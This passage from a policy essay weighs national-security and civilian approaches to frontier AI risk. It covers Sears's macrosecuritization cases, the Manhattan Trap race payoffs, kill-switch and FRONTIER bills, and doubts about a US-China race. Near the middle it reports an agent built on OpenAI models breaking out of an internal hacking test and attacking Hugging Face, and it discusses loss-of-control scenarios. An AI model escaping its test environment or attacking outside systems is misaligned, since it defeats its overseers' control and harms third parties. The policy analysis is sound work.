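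Horowitz is right that the main principles survived. But the detailed duties mattered more to critics outside the government, who can more easily check whether an agency published its waivers than whether its commanders behaved responsibly. The repeal also weakens the safety advocates' reply to Khlaaf and Myers West. Agencies must still test their AI, but they are no longer explicitly told to stop using a system that fails. The new governance policy could restore some of what was lost. But Trump removed Biden's policy in a single sentence, and another president could remove the new one just as easily unless Congress writes it into law, as Nguyen recommends.

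### Critics with opposite remedies

In September 2026 Matthew Petti argued in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the AI safety movement was making AI less safe. Petti thinks safety advocates want an "unaccountable monopoly" to control the technology because of an almost religious belief that superintelligence is coming. In Petti's view, a ban on uncontrolled research would require tyrannical enforcement, and the public would lose both its understanding of AI and the tools to defend itself against harmful uses. Petti cites *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known people in AI safety. Even in the happier one, the US government forces all AI companies to merge under presidential control.

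In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers a more cynical charge, that companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will ban their competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it only partly answers Petti, because sincere people can also create a monopoly. Petti's charge applies well to Aschenbrenner's proposed Project but much less well to a public testing law, especially one that exempts small developers.

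Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing journalist who covers national security, also fears concentrated power but wants the public to take over that power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he objects to a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But his complaint resembles Khlaaf and Myers West's, because a company is proposing how many casualties are too many.

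A few days later, Ackerman (2026) wrote in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get no compensation. Ackerman sees AI companies as already part of the "Security State". An earlier Forever Wars article, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, cited Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

Ackerman would take over the companies using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. This is a strange choice for a critic of the security state, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the same law to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026), found the law ambiguous in ways that could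 help either side. A successful seizure would also put the companies under the president who had just repealed NSM-25.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want public ownership if investors abandon the two companies, so that the models could serve democratic values instead of profit. The free-market R Street Institute, in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposes government control altogether and notes that people have called for it in every major technological revolution. EFF and EPIC emphasize laws and oversight more than ownership.

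### The dangers that remain

Supporters of security agencies object that hostile states will keep trying to steal models and break into hospitals whether or not civil-liberties groups approve of the NSA. If safety advocates refuse to work with the agencies, they may leave people who care less about safety to handle these dangers.

Most of these critics do not want the government to reject AI outright. Guariglia told Congress that AI could be "an incredible tool for cybersecurity" and asked for narrow regulation. The government can improve cybersecurity without collecting more information about citizens. Guariglia wants it to disclose the software flaws it finds, install updates promptly and retire unmaintained software. It could also pay to rewrite critical systems in programming languages that prevent common memory errors, which account for at least 65% of software vulnerabilities.

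Jake Laperruque (2024) of the Center for Democracy and Technology likewise accepted that AI could serve national security, provided that it worked and respected people's rights. Khlaaf and Myers West even argue partly on military grounds, saying that a commercial model can give an enemy new ways into a weapons system, for instance by tampering with the public data used to train the model.

Some testing requires secret information, as Hendrycks and colleagues argued about weapons of mass destruction. NSM-25 showed how security agencies could do that testing without taking over the rest. The civilian institute led unclassified testing, while the NSA and the Energy Department ran classified tests for hacking and nuclear risks. Both agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules.

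The objection is stronger on timing. Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge that a society can take years or even decades to agree on tolerable risks, which is far too slow for anyone who, like Aschenbrenner, expects superintelligence in 2028. They propose that the military keep applying existing standards to its own systems in the interim, but those standards would not stop a private company or a foreign state from building a dangerous model.

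## The AI safety case against a national framing

Some AI safety advocates share most of Aschenbrenner's beliefs about superintelligence but reject his conclusion. They think superintelligence could arrive soon and kill everyone, and they want governments to act urgently. They want governments to present it as a danger to all of humanity, because they fear a contest between nations would make an uncontrollable system more likely.

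### Sears's ten cases

Their main historical evidence comes from Nathan Sears's 2023 University of Toronto dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, about why states do so little about dangers that could destroy them all.

Sears found that people describe such dangers in two competing ways, as a threat to humanity or as a threat to the nation, and that the great powers decide which description prevails. They can act on the danger when they agree that it is shared, but when the national description wins, they fear their rivals more than the danger itself. Sears called the result "macrosecuritization failure", in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of a threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

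Sears looked at ten cases. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher who has built on this work, counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six are the control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the later campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. Sears studied three in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups influenced the government, and what leaders personally believed about the threat.

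The ten cases are a small sample, and they overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they cover about six separate dangers. Another problem is that intense rivalry might cause both the national framing and the failure to cooperate, in which case changing the framing would help little. Sears's own emphasis on the balance of power is consistent with this explanation.

The classification is also open to dispute. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. In *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They find the existing explanations unconvincing and look for a better one in how people think about time, since accepting a warning of extinction means accepting that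 humanity's time may run out.

The two accounts don't always compete, either. Lewis-Jones (2025), who applies Sears's ideas to nuclear politics, notes that they are often intertwined. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons made everyone safer, but it also suited the countries that already had them. Sears's cases are a good reason to expect trouble when rivals turn a shared danger into a contest, but they don't show how much of that trouble the framing causes.

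### Futerman's attack on Aschenbrenner

In 2024 Futerman used Sears's thesis to criticize *Situational Awareness*. By his count, the essay mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it mostly treats China as the enemy, whereas other safety advocates would say the enemy is superintelligence itself.

Aschenbrenner had called his government project a forecast. Futerman replied that the project would be so expensive that no government would pay for it unless someone first persuaded officials that the nation's survival was at stake. Without that persuasion, Futerman argued, AGI might take much longer, and states would give up less by pausing because they had never planned to fund the project.

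He also doubted that the United States would spend its lead on safety. Officials would have to see AI as a struggle for survival to build the lead, then stop seeing it that way to use the lead for caution, while their rival was still trying to catch up. They might not feel ahead even with a large lead, since American officials worried during the Cold War about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

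Readers who replied online mostly agreed that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause without arguing against it, but two still leaned towards his side. One thought security officials might be the only people able to interest a Republican administration in AI safety, and asked what the alternative was if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity was likely to work. Futerman answered that ordinary measures such as technical standards and tests were already making progress, and that a national contest would endanger them.

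Another reader traced the disagreement to how hard people think "alignment" is, meaning getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Those who agree with Aschenbrenner that a few extra months of work could make the difference will value a lead very highly, while those who think the problem could take decades will see little use in one.

### Talk of a race

Concern about describing AI development as a race predates the current AI boom. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking about one. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead in AI. But they warned that talk of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also asked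 what researchers could do about this, and explored ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing to superintelligence and double their spending, Chinese officials may respond by doubling theirs, which would seem to confirm the Americans' belief and could start a real race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but fear that it may feel compelled to start if this belief becomes widely accepted in the United States.

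Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024) applies the objection to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls the contest for AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. He thinks researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. He doesn't believe companies that claim to have a secret solution to the control problem, because a company that might lose the race would want its competitors to control their systems too, and so would have a strong reason to publish.

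Tegmark wants countries to develop "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for specific purposes, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for medicines and aircraft. Regulators require that jet engines fail less than about once per million hours, and Tegmark wants a similar numerical guarantee before anyone may deploy AGI. The standards would also cover development, because an uncontrolled system could do harm before its release.

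He expects each country to adopt such rules for its own protection, without waiting for a treaty. His case is therefore less opposed to national security than it first appears, because he still asks the United States to protect itself, though from AI instead of from China.

A regulator would have difficulty deciding when an AI agent that writes software had become part of an uncontrolled AGI project. Rendall and colleagues note that such agents already play a crucial role in building new AI systems. A reader of Tegmark's essay raised a different problem, that somebody who thinks a permanent dictatorship is much more likely than a loss of control might still want the democracies to race.

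### "The Manhattan Trap"

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against racing to superintelligence from the assumptions used to justify the race. It accepts, for the sake of argument, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. It argues that if both assumptions are true, a racing state faces three dangers in turn.

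The first is war, since a rival has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds, as Hendrycks and colleagues also argue. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this:

- China might not realize how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no rival to race against.
- The project might stay secret, which is unlikely when it needs enormous datacentres and power supplies.
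- China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

If the project survives, its builders may lose control of the AI system. A decisive advantage probably requires the system to improve very quickly, because slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to test whether methods of control still work. Losing control would also be especially dangerous because the system could defeat any army.

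Even an AI system that obeys its owners could destroy American democracy. The few people who control it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country as well as over China. To restrain them, Aschenbrenner relies on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders. But a government that can enforce its will with AI has less need of soldiers who might refuse.

This argument applies only to people who hold both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to strengthen armies and economies gradually can want an American lead without expecting a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that seeking a general technological lead is different from racing to superintelligence. The technology companies' case against regulation is mostly about that general lead.

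The danger of war also depends on what governments believe. Rendall and colleagues think officials are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that seems harmless. They consider an attack more likely once a rival's systems are visibly and rapidly improving themselves. They add that AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

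### A two-country example

Sears thought that a threat to humanity was a threat to every nation, since no nation can outlive humanity, and so a state that cares about its survival ought to remove the threat. Katzke and Futerman show why it might not. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Suppose they also consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. A government that thinks only of national survival will then build superintelligence and accept the 10% risk.

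Whether two such governments can avoid a race depends on the size of the risks. In this example, each country chooses to race or show restraint. If both show restraint, each gets 6 points. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. A catastrophe leaves everyone with nothing, so each payoff from a race must be multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both restrain | Lone racer | Country that restrains alone | Both race |
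| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% if one races, 30% if both do | 6 each | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 each |
| 50% if one races, 60% if both do | 6 each | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 5 × 0.4 = 2 each |

At the lower risks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other country restrains itself, and 3.5 instead of 1.6 if the other country races. Both therefore race and get 3.5, although both would prefer the 6 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help, because each country gains by breaking them.

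At the higher risks, a country does better by holding back if the other holds back (a payoff of 6 rather than 5), but it still does better by racing if the other races (2 rather than 1). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If p is the probability that the other country will hold back, the expected payoff is 6p + 1(1 − p) for restraint and 5p + 2(1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better when p is above one half.

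Katzke and Futerman think that superintelligence creates a trust dilemma and that a treaty could therefore work with imperfect inspections. The payoffs in their illustration favour restraint. Each country gets 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a country that is more than about 11% confident the other will also restrain itself. How good the inspections must be therefore depends heavily on how bad leaders expect a race to be.

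*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and the harm from a catastrophe can exceed the value of winning. By the model's formulas, two equally strong countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, both race if the harm to each from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

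The result changes when one country has a lead. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both countries made the same choice, and a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. The leader then does best to pause, but the country behind does best to race, because skipping precautions is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". An American lead might therefore make caution reasonable for the United States but less attractive to China, which should worry Amodei and Aschenbrenner.

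This simple example scores a catastrophe at zero, only slightly worse than losing. If leaders scored it below −10, restraint would be the best reply to restraint even at the lower risks. The example also assumes that both countries estimate the risks alike. If Washington believes the lower figures and Beijing the higher ones, Washington will race, and Beijing, expecting this, will race too, even though it considers the race disastrous.

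Real governments can also change course as they learn more, or continue development with more safety work. Other countries may join the race, and a country that loses may keep building. People within each government have their own interests. A president, for example, may face an election before the benefits of restraint arrive. Companies may race even when governments would prefer them not to.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a pause more likely. They cite scientists' warnings, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was proven safe. But the polls they cite are American, and a trust dilemma requires both governments to take the danger seriously.

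### Acting for humanity

No government represents all of humanity, so appeals on humanity's behalf achieve little unless the great powers take them up. Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that cooperation is especially difficult while a technology is new, because states don't yet know what it will do and some are much better placed than others to exploit it. Cooperation gets easier later, but by then society has organized itself around the technology and is reluctant to change.

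Futerman sees an advantage in acting early. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union would not give up its own programme first. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither side would have to give it up. The United States and China began a dialogue on AI in 2026, but an agreement to stop would be much harder to reach.

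An agreement would also need inspections. Katzke and Futerman draw on research showing that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and when the technology is not so widespread that inspections expose other secrets. They admit that AI in general meets neither condition. They argue that a project to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need the largest datacentres, which satellites can see.

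They also acknowledge that this would be harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use far fewer chips. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the rate used earlier to estimate China's lag, a model that needed 216,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in three years. Rendall and colleagues expect developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. A treaty might therefore gain time for safety research but could not keep the technology out of reach forever.

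For this reason they put more hope in sharing safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing research doesn't require inspectors. But a method that makes AI obey its owners more reliably also makes it more useful to an army, so governments may want to keep the best methods secret.

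Even if a global appeal succeeded, somebody would still have to decide what humanity needs, and powerful states could present their own interests as everyone's. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to Sears's earlier proposal for a security policy that would protect humanity as a whole. They point out that the usual idea of security developed around the nation-state, so applying it to the whole planet might not remove the habits that worried Wæver.

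Hobson and Corry also warn against treating distant risks like direct threats, because measures against a risk can spread widely and have no obvious end. Their main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they believe leads to surveillance of the entire planet.

Some proposals for controlling AI support this warning. Tegmark expects that once the United States and China have their own standards, they will cooperate in "strong-arming the rest of the world". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, argued in *Time* in 2023 that states enforcing a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue datacentre. Katzke and Futerman think force would rarely be necessary, because governments that understood the danger would have little reason to cheat. A treaty with published rules and inspectors who answered to all its members would protect smaller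 countries better than an ultimatum from two great powers, but negotiating it would take longer.

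## The case for keeping AI risk under civilian regulation

Governments already control some dangerous technologies without emergency powers. Aircraft makers and drug companies test their products against published rules and report accidents, and they can take the regulator to court. Many people who accept that advanced AI needs oversight want a civilian regulator to treat it the same way.

### Threats, risks and ordinary politics

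Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the languages of both threat and risk in American policy, and they compare the two with ordinary politics. If a model could help somebody design a pathogen, officials who see a threat look for the enemy who would use it, while those who see a risk add precautions such as DNA screening. In ordinary politics, officials weigh the danger against other benefits, such as new medicines, and look for a compromise.

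The two researchers found that the approach tends to depend on the institution. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 interim report. Militarization accounted for 10.7% of the subject labels the researchers gave to passages in that report, compared with 1.6% in Biden's 2023 order. Regulation accounted for 3.3% in the report and 20.3% in the order. Two documents are not much evidence, but they suggest that a government that assigns AI to a security body also gets that body's way of describing the problem.

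Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer to treat AI as a risk to be managed rather than as a threat. Some dangers from AI will never go away, so governments need permanent rules more than emergency measures. Rival countries can also cooperate more easily when neither is treated as the enemy. Talk of threats keeps up a sense of crisis and can draw money away from other priorities. But risk management can also make people feel permanently insecure and encourage them to monitor their own behavior, so the researchers hope that AI will eventually become a matter of ordinary politics.

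Supporters of civilian regulation don't reject national-security measures altogether. If the United States makes companies protect their model weights from China, terrorists will also find the weights harder to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep the technology from its adversaries, and this made everyone safer.

Much AI policy can be made without securitizing AI. Reports like those Biden's order required from developers, for example, are routine in other industries. But Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. People who believe only such strict control can prevent a catastrophe may therefore find ordinary regulation too weak.

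### "Cybersecurity" as a trump card

In October 2026, as Congress debated who should control frontier AI, Mailyn Fidler and Matt Kristoffersen (2026) welcomed its interest but worried about the terms of the debate. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, they cautioned that "cybersecurity" can replace reasoning about hard policy choices.

Fidler makes the argument in a law review article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprinted in *Cybersecurity Mission Creep in the US*. The article's precedents are misinformation, children's use of social media, antitrust, alleged misconduct by journalists, and sex trafficking. Each was seen as important but not existential until policymakers presented it as a cybersecurity problem. The antitrust example resembles the 2021 letter in which former security officials warned Congress against restricting big technology companies.

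Once policymakers label a problem a national-security matter, security seems to outweigh every other concern. The debate narrows to security, and opponents may respond with a claim that is also meant to override all others, such as a free-speech challenge. Officials then defer to supposed specialists, and the public finds it harder to see who made the decision and why. Fidler thinks this can erode trust in government.

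The June 2026 order shows how treating AI risk as a national-security matter can narrow a policy. The NSA director designates models by their hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could escape designation. A hacking test also can't determine how long a delay for review is justified, who should pay if a model causes harm, or whether a start-up should face the same rules as Google.

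The precedents fit AI imperfectly, because a model that can break into banks is a cybersecurity problem, and officials should consult hacking experts when judging it. Fidler and Kristoffersen's warning matters most for the decisions that remain after those experts have reported what the model can do.

### Resilience instead of restricted access

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the belief in superintelligence that underlies many emergency proposals. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because businesses adopt inventions much more slowly than researchers make them.

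Some proponents of civilian regulation recommend preparing for catastrophic risks through resilience, making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than keeping powerful AI in a few hands. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records after an attack, whichever model the attackers used, but restricting one model protects the hospital only until the attackers can get an equally capable one.

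Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal. Compulsory incident reports would help by providing evidence about which dangers are real. They argue that drastic measures to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Two events in 2026 made this view harder to defend. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, which, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos*, found flaws in major software that decades of extensive review had missed. Within days, senior federal financial officials met the heads of large banks to discuss it. In July OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

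The July breach suggests that AI is not easy to control. But Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes recent testing failures to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the breach pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. If they are right, regulators could prevent many such accidents by enforcing ordinary standards.

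Mythos is a bigger problem for the decades-long timetable because, although businesses may take that long to reorganize around AI, attackers can use a new hacking tool at once. A hospital may need years to replace old software, and temporarily limiting access to the tool could give the hospital time to make repairs. Governments may therefore need some restrictions while they build resilience.

### Three bills in Congress

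On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, House members introduced two very different bills. One of them, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would give authority to the Commerce Department and independent auditors. Fidler and Kristoffersen note that its sponsors argued AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

Obernolte and Franklin's bill would give AI developers duties that apply before anything goes wrong. The duties depend on the developer's size and fall mainly on the largest companies and the most advanced models. They include risk-management plans, outside audits, incident reports and "model cards", which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

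The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their AI systems down. In an emergency, the secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The secretary could act in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer did not intend, according to *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

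The AI kill switch bill would not have covered the OpenAI breach that preceded it, which began in a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. To be covered, a system must also have cost more than $100 million to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials applied the revenue test to each model separately, a new model would be exempt when people knew least about it, and its successor might replace it before it qualified.

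Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed a different kill switch, which would leave the power to stop a model with private actors. This would avoid giving a security agency control over a commercial product. But a company would then have to decide whether to switch off a model that earns it billions of dollars.

| Bill | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Position at the start of December 2026 |
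| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department and independent auditors | The size of the developer and how advanced its models are | Sponsors have outlined changes but not published new text |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of homeland security | A risky action that the developer did not intend | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Kennedy's bill | Private actors | An emergency | The Senate blocked it in September |

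Outsiders would learn the most under the FRONTIER Act, because they could compare a company's model cards and plans with its conduct. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies would report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the public would depend on the department to share those reports. Under Kennedy's approach, a company that shut down its own model would have little commercial reason to explain why.

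Both House bills may change. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In November Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter laws. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the kill-switch bill before its term ends in early January, when unfinished bills expire. He is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, so he evidently doesn't think an emergency switch is enough.

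### The forecast of a security takeover

In March 2025 Leicht argued that there was little sign of security agencies taking over AI, although supporters of civilian regulation often hear that this will happen whatever Congress does. Pentagon spending on AI was a tiny part of the defence budget. When Trump presented Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion of private money in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian matters, though he could easily have claimed a strategic victory. China's government, too, seemed to treat AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers.

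Leicht also thought that the next few generations of AI would be much more useful to businesses than to armies, which need greater reliability. Phones and the internet remained largely commercial despite their great strategic importance. Leicht believed that free-market conservatives, opponents of an arms race and AI safety advocates could form a coalition to keep AI policy in the open.

Leicht warned that the forecasts could still help bring about a takeover, because think tanks and campaigners who believe them rewrite their proposals in security terms so that officials will listen. Money and attention follow, and officials then hear about AI mainly as a security problem. Leicht joked about hurrying to rename the safety institute, which Britain had just done.

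Leicht was right that support for heavy state control was weak. Trump's June order followed more than a year of what the law firm Paul Weiss called a "totally hands-off approach", and even the order's review was voluntary.

Leicht underestimated how soon AI would matter to security agencies, though he had acknowledged that an outside shock could change the politics. Mythos provided that shock about a year later. According to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), companies with early access warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure, and officials considered clamping down until Silicon Valley's allies pushed back. By that summer, Leicht's *Locked Down* described frontier AI as visibly strategic and "far outside anyone's control".

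Officials changed course after a real model alarmed them, which is evidence that the forecasts were not purely self-fulfilling. The forecasts may still have influenced whom officials turned to for help. If the government had spent 2025 building a strong civilian regulator, it might have given that regulator the job that went to the NSA.

### Secrets, staff and speed

Civilian bodies are at a serious disadvantage when a model is dangerous, because they may not know how foreign hackers work and because testing is expensive. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder hacking test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments, the company's chief executive said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

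Fees on the largest developers could cover that sum, and fees helped speed up American drug reviews. But money alone won't give a regulator the NSA's knowledge, and buying security flaws would support the market that also supplies hostile governments. An intelligence agency could instead run the secret test and report the result to the regulator, much as Biden's 2024 memorandum arranged.

Decisions could be divided the same way, with the NSA reporting what a model can do and the regulator deciding how to respond under published rules. If a company appealed, a judge could examine the secret evidence in a closed hearing. There is a partial precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a civilian body, uses intelligence about likely attackers to set security rules for power plants and keeps sensitive details secret. RAND has studied the nuclear, chemical and health-care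 industries for lessons on how to enforce security standards at AI companies.

Under proposals for a German AI institute, it would test frontier models and regularly brief the whole government. It would have no regulatory powers, so that developers would trust it, according to LawAI. Its tests would cover biological and chemical dangers and loss of control as well as hacking, so they would be less narrow than the NSA's. The drawback is that another body would have to act on its findings.

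Outside auditors could add a check that does not depend on the government. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors can verify that companies follow limits on how they develop and release frontier models. Such audits would be especially useful when officials want a model for their own purposes and so have a reason to overlook its faults.

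Civilian regulation has more difficulty acting quickly. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the government used export-control law against Anthropic in June, and two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. Ordinary rule-making could not have worked so fast. But Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* described the legal authority as plausible and the facts as murky, and Rasser wants the government to have options short of a shutdown.

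A law could let the homeland security secretary restrict a model for a short period, such as two weeks. The restriction would then lapse unless the civilian regulator renewed it and published its reasons, with a secret annex if necessary. This would combine the emergency power in the AI Kill Switch Act with the audits and reports in the FRONTIER Act. It would work only if the regulator had enough expertise and independence to refuse a renewal.

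Congress would also have to pass it. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By contrast, Trump issued both the June order and the national-security memorandum within a week.

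## Is there a race with China of the kind that is claimed?

Arguments for acting faster than Congress usually does often depend on China. The Trump administration even put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI plan, as *Against racing to AGI* notes, though that paper doubts that a race to AGI has begun. People who talk about a race may be making any of several claims:

- China's government is trying to build AI that equals or surpasses people at most work.
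- China is close behind the United States.
- China would neglect safety to get ahead.
- Whichever country gets there first will dominate the other for good.
- It would therefore be fatal for the United States to slow down alone.

The evidence for some claims about a race with China is much better than for others. A country can be close behind, for example, because its companies want to sell cheap chatbots.

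### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, warned with Stephen Cave in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects remains one. A race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, he writes in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). He finds that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe AI. He sees a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies.

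He adds that many who promote the story gain from it through investments, looser rules or political influence, though their motives aren't evidence of what China is doing.

Governments may act on the claim that there is a race with China whether or not it is true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes reporters who recalled that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Essays published by a Cambridge project in June 2026 argue that the race framing is powerful mainly because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

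People who think China is racing can point to a 2022 review of Chinese scientific papers by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It concluded that China was seriously pursuing general AI, partly by routes that get less attention in the West, such as brain-inspired computing. Race language has also become common in China. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July 2026 Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote a year earlier, may have been right at the time.

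A more worrying reply is that intentions can change faster than capabilities. A country with skilled researchers, large datacentres and models only months behind American ones could start racing soon after its leaders decided to, and the United States might get little warning. This is a good reason to watch China closely, but a weaker reason for the United States to race now, because doing so might prompt Chinese leaders to race too.

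### What China's government and companies want

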